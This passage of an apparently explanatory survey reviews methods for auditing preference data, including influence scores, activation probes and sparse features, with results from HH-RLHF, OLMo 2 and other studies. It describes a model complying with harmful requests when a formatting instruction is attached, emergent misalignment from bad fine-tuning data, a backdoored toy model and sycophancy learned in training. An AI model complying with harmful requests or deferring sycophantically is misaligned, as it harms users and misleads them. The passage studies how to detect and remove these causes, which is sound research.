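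The judges did not know the original labels, but they could see which response was longer, and the two authors knew the study was about labels that favour length. If that made them lean toward the shorter response, it would have raised the count of mislabelled pairs in the suspect group, where long chosen responses should be common. The survey also had no comparison group of the pairs in which the chosen response was longest relative to the rejected one, so we can't tell how many of the 47 errors an auditor could have found by counting words.

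One of the suspect sycophancy pairs shows how hard it can be to judge which response is better. A user corrects the assistant about Myanmar and quotes an account of the 2021 coup. In the chosen response, the assistant apologises at length, condemns the coup and describes itself as a human rights organisation. In the rejected response, it is calmer but assures the user that it has already updated its databases, which chat models don't do mid-conversation. Preferring the rejected response is reasonable, but training on it would reward a false statement.

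### Swapping the suspect labels

Min and colleagues also swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs in the datasets with planted flips and retrained the model. Swapping 9.84% of the length labels raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% on held-out pairs whose better response was shorter, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on those whose better response was longer. The retrained model picked the shorter response 64% of the time when it was better and 62% of the time when it was worse, so it had learned to favor shorter responses almost regardless of quality.

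Accuracy was already near chance before the swap. The model trained on the planted flips, whose gradients supplied the scores, was right on 47% of the held-out pairs overall, and a model trained on the original labels was right on 49%. Apparently a reward model's gradients can separate long choices from short ones even if the model judges quality no better than chance. This is encouraging for detecting flipped labels, but it makes the length run weak evidence that relabelling improves a reward model.

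The sycophancy run is more convincing. After 6.26% of the labels were swapped, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on the 171 held-out pairs where the chosen response was less sycophantic, and fell from 74% to 68% on 150 pairs where it was more sycophantic. Overall, it rose from 64% to 70%. But the 171 pairs were also the target set used to choose which labels to swap, so part of the gain may come from fitting the test data.

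Both runs lost some accuracy on pairs where people did prefer the longer or warmer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar loss with other corrections for length. These weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response.

### Where the target pairs come from

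These results depend on a well-matched target set. The reward model's confidence, which needs no target set, had an AUC of 0.616 for length, almost the same as influence scores with target pairs from HelpSteer2. Computing gradients therefore has little advantage over using confidence when the target set is poorly matched.

Min and colleagues simulated how a few expert labels might improve a non-expert's judgement. People had rated the responses in HelpSteer2 for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated expert, Alice, weighted these ratings sensibly and labelled 432 pairs. A simulated non-expert, Bob, weighted them poorly, for example by giving verbosity nearly three times the weight of correctness, and labelled 8,218 pairs. About 73% of his labels matched the ones Alice would have given.

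The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and scored his pairs against Alice's. They then split his pairs at the median score and fitted a linear classifier to tell the suspect half from the rest using only the four ratings. They used the classifier's weights as Bob's new weights, and his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%. The same procedure based on activation distances lowered his agreement. Such an audit could show labellers which quality they weight too heavily, which is more useful than a list of bad pairs. But the simulation assumes that Alice and Bob perceive every response identically and differ only in their weights. Real annotators also misread responses and miss errors, which new weights would not fix.

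### Tracing losses in trustworthiness

Researchers can also use influence scores to trace a change in a model's behaviour to the training examples behind it. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tried this on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They tested each model before training, after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from about 100,000 HH-RLHF pairs, and again after preference training, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models became better at recognising immoral actions, and their toxicity barely changed. However, they agreed with stereotypes 150% more often on average, their accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 25%, and they leaked private information 12% more often.

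For each behaviour, Li and colleagues built a target set from the model's answers before and after a training step. They scored the training examples with DataInf, the approximation that Min and colleagues also used, and divided every score by the largest in the dataset so that scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score marks an example that pushed the model in the direction it had moved. The average score measures how much the whole step contributed to the change, but it is hard to compare across behaviours because one extreme example shrinks all the other scores. Li and colleagues note that a low average usually means that a few examples caused most of the change.

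The evidence that these scores identify the right examples is weak. Li and colleagues picked out training pairs that looked harmful and found that the scores mostly matched their judgment. Without scores for a matched set of harmless-looking pairs, we can't tell how often the method would have flagged those too. They suggest removing the worst examples, but their main experiments do not retrain a model without them. Their use of the method also departs further from its assumptions than Min and colleagues' does. DataInf suits the small matrices of LoRA, but training had changed all the weights of these models, so the researchers had to convert the changes to LoRA form afterwards. They defend the approach on the grounds that the losses are convex, but the losses are convex in the model's outputs, not in its parameters.

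Testing the model after each training stage narrows down the cause without influence scores. Most of the increase in stereotyping and most of the loss in truthfulness came during supervised fine-tuning, which uses the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones. A preference label affects that step only by deciding which response the model copies, so if both responses in a pair agree with the user's mistake, swapping the label changes little. A standard toxicity classifier rated 5.7% of the chosen responses as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Copying the chosen responses therefore still teaches some toxicity, and in the experiments toxicity rose slightly during fine-tuning. It fell in the second step, where comparing the chosen responses with the rejected ones teaches the model to avoid it.

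### Pruning the pairs that look harmful

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested whether removing high-scoring pairs from the training data produces a better reward model. They scored summary pairs from TL;DR, a collection of human judgements, against 100 target pairs, then removed the ones scored as most harmful and retrained the model from scratch. Removing 10% of the pairs worked best, raising accuracy by 1.5% over training on everything. This gain is not statistically significant, because the margin of error on an accuracy figure is about 3 points with 1,000 test pairs. It is also the best result from several pruning levels, so it may be overstated.

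Pruning 10% of pairs by influence did better than removing random pairs, while pruning by gradient similarity (influence without the Hessian) did about as well as random removal. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian measures, helps identify harmful pairs. But noise may explain the difference, because the two methods ranked largely the same pairs as worst, and removing nearly the same pairs should give nearly the same model.

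Removing the most helpful pairs had a much larger effect. The reward model's accuracy fell to chance without the best 30% by gradient similarity, and to roughly 56% without the best 30% by influence. The scores therefore do reflect what the model learns. The small gain from pruning may reflect how little there was to learn, since Fein and Aranguiz-Dias had discarded the original posts to save computation. Without the original post, neither a reward model nor a score derived from it can identify which of two summaries is accurate.

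### Why the most helpful pairs may not be the best

Influence scores measure agreement with a target set, which has flaws of its own. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how those flaws affect the highest-ranked pairs. They trained two small language models with DPO on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings rather than from people. After each pass through the data, they ranked the pairs by gradient similarity to 3,000 target pairs, divided them into three equal groups and continued training on one group at a time.

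Training on the most harmful third made the model worse on 300 test pairs, as expected. Training on the most helpful third lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, because the model kept widening its margin on a few pairs while doing worse on many others. Training on the middle third improved the model steadily. Zhang and colleagues conclude that very high scores indicate overfitting to the target set, and they propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only the pairs with medium scores.

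Another possible explanation is that the model overfits to the helpful third. A pair can get an extreme score only if its gradient is large, so the helpful third also moves the model furthest at each step, and repeating large steps on a small set of pairs easily leads to overfitting. According to the paper, the middle third includes pairs that the model has already learned well, which hardly move it. Comparing the groups with the total change to the model held equal would help to separate the two explanations.

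Exact scores for the 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on a one-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues also devised a cheaper substitute. They train a copy of the model on the target set and measure how much lower the copy's loss on a pair is than the current model's. Suppose that the copy is one small gradient step away, at θ − η∇L(target), where η is the step size. Then to a first approximation

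ℓ(pair; θ) − ℓ(pair; copy) ≈ η · ∇L(target)ᵀ∇ℓ(pair),

which is the gradient-similarity score multiplied by a constant. This needs no gradient for individual training pairs. They combine it with the DPO reward margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and keep the pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures. Scoring the same 5,000 pairs this way took about five minutes.

They then applied the substitute to about 49,000 pairs and trained larger models. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred each trained model's answers to its SFT checkpoint's answers on the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval.

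| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4's ratings | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% selected by an outside reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% in the middle range for this model | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The 36% that this selection drops | 61.2% | 58.3% |

These gains are far larger than the one on TL;DR, and the last row is good evidence that the dropped pairs were less useful for training, though it is less clear that they were mislabelled. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in the target set, the selection still gave 80.4% for Llama and 68.4% for Qwen, better than training on all the pairs. A target set with so many flipped labels contains little information about which responses are better, so some of the benefit must have another source. The reward margin doesn't use the target set at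 all, and dropping pairs with extreme margins may make training more stable.

### Whether a pair can be flawed in itself

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of a preference pair depends on the model, so a pair that helps one model may harm another. The pairs selected for different models overlapped only in part, and more within a family of models than between families. Using the same filter for every model was also less reliable than selecting pairs for each one. On a benchmark of 80 questions, filtering by GPT-4's ratings raised Llama's win rate from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%.

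This evidence is indirect because the main experiments do not train one model on the pairs selected for another. Partial overlap could also be noise, since two training runs of the same model may produce different rankings. The overlap between two such runs would be the natural baseline.

However, the formula itself makes influence scores depend partly on the model. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, the pair whose response was chosen only for its length had a score of +0.755 under a model that gave quality and length a weight of 0.5 each. If the weight on length is 3 and the Hessian stays the same, the score drops to about +0.18. The pair looks less suspect under the second model, even though that model is far more biased toward length, because the model has already learned the preference for length that the pair reflects.

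Whether a label is wrong does not depend on the model. The HH-RLHF pair that offers a jump-start to someone locked out of their car is wrong by the dataset's own standard. How much harm the pair does depends on the model, the target set and the stage of training. If people check a list of suspect pairs and correct the labels, everyone who later trains on the dataset benefits. If they instead list pairs to prune for one model, a developer with a different model would have to compute a new list. Auditors would probably find more label errors for the same effort by running the audit on several unrelated models and first reading the pairs flagged for all of them, though they could still miss a flaw that every model has already learned.

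## Tracing a behaviour to training pairs by comparing activations

Tracing a behaviour to training pairs by comparing activations takes less compute than calculating influence scores. An auditor who has the model from before and after preference training can compare the two versions' answers to see what changed, then look for training pairs whose chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri developed this method in Goodfire's study of OLMo 2. They traced a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted, then retrained the model on edited data to test the result.

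### Two differences and an angle

The method starts with prompts that the SFT checkpoint and the DPO model answer differently. For each prompt, the auditor runs both answers through the SFT checkpoint and averages the activations at one layer over the tokens. Subtracting the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's average gives a behaviour difference vector. The mean of these vectors over many prompts is the probe.

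Each training pair has a datapoint difference vector, which is the chosen response's average activation minus the rejected response's. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between this vector and the probe, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The score ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).

The SFT checkpoint processes every response, including those the DPO model generated, so the activation differences reflect only the texts, not the change in the model's weights.

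Suppose a layer has only two activations, one that rises when a response complies with a request and one that rises with the response's length. On one prompt, the DPO answer averages (4, 3) and the SFT answer (0, 1), a difference of (4, 2). On another prompt, the averages are (5, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (4, 0). The probe is the mean of the two differences, (4, 1).

| Training pair | Chosen minus rejected | Cosine similarity |
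|---|---|---|
| Chosen complies, rejected refuses | (3, 1) | 0.997 |
| Chosen refuses, rejected complies | (−3, 0) | −0.970 |
| Both comply, chosen is longer | (0, 2) | 0.243 |
| Chosen is very slightly more compliant and longer | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.997 |

Swapping a pair's labels reverses the sign of its score, so pairs that teach the behaviour rank highest and pairs that teach the opposite rank lowest. One weakness is that cosine similarity ignores the size of a difference, so the pair in the last row ties with the first even though its two responses are nearly identical. The score also leaves out the weight that the DPO loss gives each pair, so it measures the direction in which a pair pushes the model but not how much the model learns from it.

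The idea comes from persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector v is a probe for a character trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. Chen and colleagues used these vectors to flag fine-tuning data that would bring out the trait, with a score called the projection difference:

v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)],

where a(·) is the average activation. The subtraction matters because a model learns little from a text that it would have written anyway. Goodfire replaced the named trait with an observed change between two checkpoints, which can be any behaviour at all. In place of the model's own response it used the rejected one, which a preference dataset already contains.

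### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints are public, so outsiders can compare the model before and after DPO. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations, Goodfire noticed harmful requests that ended with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The 7-billion-parameter model complied with these far more often after DPO. On one prompt, compliance rose from 0% to 95% of 100 sampled answers. Without the formatting instruction, both checkpoints refused. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

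To build the probe, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and attached one to three formatting instructions to each. They sampled 100 answers from both checkpoints, with and without the instructions, and had GPT-5-mini score the answers for toxicity. They kept only the 150 prompts on which the DPO model gave harmful answers with the instructions attached and every other combination of checkpoint and instructions scored zero.

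They then steered the SFT checkpoint by adding the probe to its activations as it answered. The checkpoint began to comply with harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction, but still refused nearly all harmful requests without one. This is good evidence that the probe, at least when added to the model, captures this particular behaviour rather than a general willingness to comply. The training pairs closest to the probe may not be as specific.

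In the pairs at the top of the ranking, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Many of the prompts had detailed instructions about tone and format. The five highest scores were between 0.57 and 0.59. In the pairs at the bottom, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied.

Goodfire describes many of the top pairs as apparently mislabelled, but this is less certain than their role in the behaviour. In the five examples it summarises, users request crude or sexual comedy or mockery of a public figure, and people would disagree about whether a model should refuse some of these requests. The label on one of the lowest-ranked pairs is at least as questionable, since the chosen response declines to write a sarcastic review of a children's television show. The probe ranks that pair low because refusing is the opposite of the behaviour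 under study. No one judged a blind sample of the flagged pairs, whereas Min and colleagues' reviewers did so for HH-RLHF.

The labelling method suggests how such pairs arose. Several of the 20 source models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The best answer became the chosen response, and a random one of the others became the rejected response. When one model refused and another complied, the label depended on how the rubric weighed safety against following instructions.

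### Retraining on the edited data

Goodfire edited the 378,000-pair dataset, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint and tested each new model on 120 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest scores, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful answers by 63% relative to a model retrained on all the pairs. Swapping the labels of those pairs instead cut it by 78%, because the swapped pairs train the model to refuse. Swapping also slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while filtering did not noticeably affect GSM8K or instruction following. Both edits made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

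The largest reduction in harmful answers, 84%, came from dropping source models, with no significant change on GSM8K. For each of the 20 models, the researchers calculated what share of its chosen responses fell among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then removed every pair with a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. This edit is much less targeted than the others. If the 20 models had contributed equally, it would remove about 37% of the data, or roughly 139,000 pairs. The 84% is also the best of several attempts, since each way of ranking the pairs picked out a different set of four models. That result came from a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 behaviour vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity.

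These results show that the flagged pairs, as a group, contributed to the behaviour, but tests with an LLM judge suggest that the formatting instructions in the training prompts mattered little. The judge, GPT-5-mini, ranked pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one, and asking it to consider instruction-following as well did not improve filtering. Perhaps DPO weakened refusals in general, and the formatting instruction only revealed the weakness.

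### The gradient method and the judge

Goodfire also compared the probe with a gradient method that Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *LESS* for choosing instruction data. LESS estimates how far one training step on an example would lower the loss on a target set. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using the history of its gradients, so the model does not move straight down the gradient. LESS therefore compares the target gradient with the step that Adam would take:

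score = sum over checkpoints of η · cos(∇L(target), Adam step for the example),

where η is the learning rate. The Adam step depends on earlier gradients, so the method begins with a short warm-up run on 5% of the data. It trains only LoRA weights and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Xia and colleagues chose cosine similarity because the plain dot product favoured short examples, whose gradients tend to be larger under the usual loss.

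Goodfire adapted LESS to DPO by taking the gradient of the DPO loss on each preference pair. The target set used the same 150 prompts as the probe, with a harmful answer labelled as chosen and a harmless one as rejected. A pair with a high score therefore pushes the model toward the harmful behaviour.

The probe gave the largest reduction when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the judge and LESS both did better at the smallest number of pairs the researchers tried removing. This matters to an auditor who plans to read the flagged pairs, since a person might read 3,000 of them but probably not 30,000. Because LESS leaves out the Hessian, we can't tell from this comparison how the probe would do against a full influence function.

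Scoring the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on an H100 processor and cost $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500. The $30 excludes building the probe, which required about 3.2 million sampled answers if the researchers ran every combination in full. The judge's $500 covered about 756,000 responses, so scoring the 3.2 million answers at the same price per response would cost about $2,100, although short refusals would lower that. LESS needed the same 150 prompts as the probe, but the judge did not. The probe is therefore the cheapest option when an auditor already has prompts that show the behaviour, or can find them with a smaller search.

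### Looking for a behaviour nobody has named

An auditor may not know what to look for, so Goodfire tried skipping the averaged probe. The researchers took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, computed a behaviour difference vector for each, and compared each vector with the datapoint vectors of randomly drawn training pairs. They arranged the similarities in a grid and used a standard clustering algorithm to place similar rows and columns next to each other.

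Some of the resulting blocks contained harmless changes, such as different formatting and wordier greetings. Others contained harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO model answered. The training pairs linked to these requests fell into two groups, one where the chosen response complied and one where it refused. The second group should have taught the model to refuse. This suggests that the dataset contained contradictory examples of when to refuse, and that the pairs favouring compliance had more influence on the model.

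However, only some of the harmful prompts in these blocks had the formatting instruction that set off the behaviour. Goodfire does not claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered the behaviour, but suggests that adding automated descriptions of the clusters might make this possible. The researchers also knew what they hoped to find when they read the grid, so a fairer test would give it to someone who had never heard of the behaviour.

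### Influence on a concept

Activations can also supply the target for an influence function. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, point out that a target made of particular answers tends to favour training examples that share their words or topic. They replace the target loss with the strength of a concept, measured as v · a(test), where v is a direction such as a persona vector or a sparse autoencoder feature and a(test) is the model's activation on a test example. Up to a sign convention, the score is

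∇(v · a(test))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(example).

The method estimates how much extra weight on a training example would strengthen the concept in the model's activations. It uses the same Hessian and example gradient as an ordinary influence function.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify this formula step by step until it becomes a comparison of activations. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. The chain rule splits what remains into three factors: the concept direction v, a matrix that links changes on the training example to changes on the test example, and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. Replacing the matrix with the identity as well leaves

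v · ∇ₐℓ(example).

Finally, they treat this gradient as proportional to the difference between the model's activations on the training response and on its own response. The result is the projection difference from the work on persona vectors. Dropping the term for the model's own response gives a simpler score, v · a(training response), which they call Vector Filter.

This gives a reason to expect that comparing activations might approximate influence, but the steps are strong simplifications. Setting the linking matrix to the identity assumes that what a model learns from one text carries over unchanged to every other text. The last step is more an analogy than a derivation. Goodfire's score for preference pairs fits the same pattern, since the DPO gradient also subtracts the rejected response's contribution from the chosen one's. Testing whether the score predicts what a model learns still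 requires retraining.

Kowal and colleagues tested all four scores on supervised fine-tuning data, not preference pairs. They mixed harmless examples with an equal number from one of four kinds of bad data: biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to mathematics problems. Training on narrow faults like these can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked the examples by score, removed the highest or lowest, and retrained the model.

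On Qwen2.5-7B, with "evil" as the concept, Concept Influence changed the behaviour more predictably than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The scores that need less compute did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the mathematics mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. An arithmetic error doesn't look evil, so a score computed only from the response can easily miss it, while a gradient can capture its effect on how the model later behaves.

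A test question about taking revenge illustrates the effect of changing the target. The fine-tuned model's reply mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by sparse autoencoder features and ranked the groups by influence. The top groups under ordinary influence functions were for legal terms, tax relief and food. Under Concept Influence, they were for conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression, and nearly all of their influence came from the bad half of the data.

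The most direct test of accuracy used a toy model with 33 million parameters, trained to print malicious text after a trigger phrase. Half of the examples contained the trigger, so a random order would get an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.5. A ranking based on features that had changed during this training reached 0.946, even though the features were chosen without knowledge of the trigger. But a fixed phrase followed by malicious text is much easier to detect than a slant in ordinary responses.

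Concept Influence takes about as long to run as ordinary influence functions, the method it modifies. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with Vector Filter. At those rates, 378,000 examples would take about 123 hours with Concept Influence and 6 hours with Vector Filter. The times for Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions exclude estimating the inverse Hessian.

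The extra computation did not help on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same 67, with an evil score of 0.8. That was the best result of any method, but training on the full dataset had raised the evil score by less than two points, so there was little harm to remove.

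### Finding bad examples and changing the model

Judging these methods by how well they separate planted bad examples from good ones can be misleading. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and ranked the examples with influence functions and with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. WildGuard separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for influence functions, but filtering by influence changed the retrained model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard.

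Harmful training examples differ in how much they contribute to misalignment. A model trained entirely on harmful career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

Paulo and colleagues also tested whether scores from one model transfer to another, which Zhang and colleagues did not do in their work on preference pairs. The scores still helped when filtering data for a different model, but worked best for the model that had produced them. This supports Goodfire's choice to take activations from the checkpoint that DPO starts from.

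### Behaviours spread across the whole dataset

Filtering can work only if the behaviour depends on a limited set of pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the activation method on OLMo 3, whose preference data is Dolci. When a user objected to the model's correct answers to factual questions, it gave them up 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Removing the highest-scoring pairs, up to 60,000 of about 260,000, had little effect.

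The pairs contain almost no examples of the behaviour. A search for users correcting facts found 11 conversations, none sycophantic. Blank and colleagues trace the problem to the models that wrote the responses. In nearly half the dataset, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model gives in to objections far more often, and DPO apparently passes this on through small differences in ordinary text. Training on a random 75,000 pairs from that part of the data brought sycophancy to about the level of the released DPO checkpoint. If any large sample teaches the behaviour, ranking individual pairs won't remove it without discarding much of the data.

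Their version of the method differed from Goodfire's, which may have made it weaker. They ran the DPO model's answers through the DPO model and the SFT model's answers through the SFT model, so their behaviour vector mixes the change in the text with the change in the weights. The answers were also very short, often a single letter, while most training responses are much longer. But the result with random samples does not depend on the probe, so it is the stronger evidence that the cause is diffuse.

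Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had similar trouble with supervised fine-tuning data for OLMo 3. They trained on a sample of about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples with variants of Goodfire's method, a trained probe, influence functions and an LLM judge. Removing the top 10% or 25% rarely did better than removing the same number at random. Refusal was the clear exception, and also the only behaviour that did not increase when they trained on coding or reasoning problems alone, which suggests that the model has to learn it from particular examples.

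The methods did work on planted data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and removed the 6,000 that each method scored highest. Misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to 6.1% with the activation method and to 12.2% with influence functions, even though influence functions removed slightly more of the bad advice. Filtering with the LLM judge reduced the rate to zero.

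Goodfire's success also involved refusal, since it traced a failure to refuse. Pairs that set a refusal against a compliant answer are easy to tell apart in activation space and make up a limited part of the dataset. The method will probably work less well for sycophancy or general tone. For these, comparing the source models may be more useful than ranking pairs. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the part of Dolci that draws its responses from a pool of 23 models, the rise in sycophancy was less than half as large.

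## Describing what annotators preferred with sparse features

Influence scores require a target set, and Goodfire's probe requires prompts on which the model has already changed its behaviour. Movva and colleagues designed What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF) for auditors who have only the preference data and don't know what might be wrong with it. The method finds the ways in which the two responses in a pair tend to differ, describes them in words and estimates which ones are associated with a response being preferred.

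The method separates a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the properties that vary between the two responses in a pair. If both responses in every pair use bullet points, the labels can't show whether annotators like them. Expressed preferences are the properties that predict which response the annotators chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can examine them before paying for any labels.

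### From two embeddings to a named feature

WIMHF subtracts the OpenAI embedding of one response from that of the other, each a vector of 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder then represents the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active per pair. Movva and colleagues train a separate autoencoder for each dataset, without using the labels. They also allow features to have negative values. A feature for emoji, for example, is positive if the first response has more of them, negative if the second does, and zero if neither does. An ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't allow negative values, so it tends to use two features for one such difference.

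To name a feature, a language model describes how the responses differ in five pairs drawn from the top 5% of the feature's values. It repeats this four times with different pairs. A second model then marks whether each description fits the first response better (+1), the second better (−1) or neither (0) for 300 held-out pairs. WIMHF keeps the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values, and drops the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

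About 20 of the 32 features pass the test, compared with about five when principal components replace the autoencoder. But the test is lenient, since with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average correlation was 0.33. Movva and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as starting points and advise reading pairs with a range of feature values.

The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

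P(first response wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·(difference in word count)),

where z is the feature's value, β its effect on the log-odds of winning, and α a constant. The γ term controls for length, which would otherwise show up in every feature that goes with longer answers. The paper reports the result as a change in win rate between pairs where the first response has more of the property and pairs where the second does. This figure is easy to misread. The researchers shuffled the order of the responses, so a change of −31 points means that a response with the property beats one without it about 35% of the time, which is 15 points below even and not 31.

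The features come from an embedding model separate from the one being trained, so they show which patterns in the labels a model could learn, but not whether a particular model will learn them. Finding that out requires features from the model itself. The choice of embedding model seems to matter little, since a rerun on HH-RLHF with an openly available one gave similar features.

The number of features matters more. On one dataset, raising it from 32 to 128 increased the distinct, well-described features from 24 to 72. The extra features did not improve predictions of the labels, so the short list captures the broad preferences. However, it may have no feature for a rare flaw.

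### How much of the labels the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets: HH-RLHF, LMArena, PRISM, Community Alignment, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference mixture for the Tulu 3 models, and a set of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. For PRISM, crowdworkers from many countries rated responses from 21 models, while Community Alignment's annotators chose among four responses from a single model.

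On five of the datasets, they compared how well three models predicted the labels. The first used only the sparse features, the second used the full difference between embeddings, and the third was a reward model they fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives each model's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embedding difference | Fine-tuned reward model |
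|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

The features achieve 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Even if the features found on HH-RLHF look harmless, most of the predictable signal there remains unexplained. Most of the loss on HH-RLHF occurs before the autoencoder is applied, because even the full embeddings predict the labels poorly. This may be partly because the embeddings cover only the responses, while the better reply often depends on what the user said. Adding terms that combine the prompt with the response raised the HH-RLHF figure from 0.647 to 0.674, closing only a small part of the gap.

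A second check used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. A language model judged whether any of the four active features matched the explanation. It found a match for 60.4% of 5,000 choices, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice. It is weaker evidence about what people prefer, because the judge ignored whether the feature and the explanation pointed in the same direction. For example, if an annotator praised a discussion of AI, a feature for not discussing AI counted as a match.

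Annotators' explanations are also an imperfect guide to what influenced them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined ratings from PRISM participants. After each conversation, they rated their chosen response on seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness, and rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice. The importance they gave a quality was associated with how strongly they perceived it in the response (a standardised association of 0.55), but barely with measured properties of the text (0.03 for the property meant to capture the quality and 0.05 for length). Yet of the 12 properties measured, length had the strongest association with the quality ratings. A participant might sincerely say that they chose a response because it was informative, when its length had helped to create that impression.

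The 0.55 may be inflated, since participants answered both sets of questions together and in similar words. Free-text comments were more useful on length, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations did give length less weight later. The Community Alignment explanations are also free text, so they may reveal more than importance ratings, at least when annotators mention something concrete.

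Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 of the strongest features. By majority, they found all 47 easy to interpret and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. They judged whether each description was clear and worth following up. This is useful to an auditor, but a description can meet both criteria and still misstate why annotators chose as they did.

### What differs and what wins in seven datasets

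PRISM and Community Alignment show why measurable preferences matter. Annotators for both datasets received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment, they differ in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations or practical steps versus advice about mindset. This is probably because PRISM's responses came from 21 different models, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to write four answers that reflect diverse values. A developer who used PRISM to learn about people's values would mostly learn how they react when a model avoids a topic.

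The table shows some of the expressed preferences. The last column converts the change in win rate into approximately how often a response with the property beats one of equal length without it.

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 35% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 60% |
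| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 33% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 | 46% |
| Community Alignment | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 | 33% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of a list | −48 | 26% |

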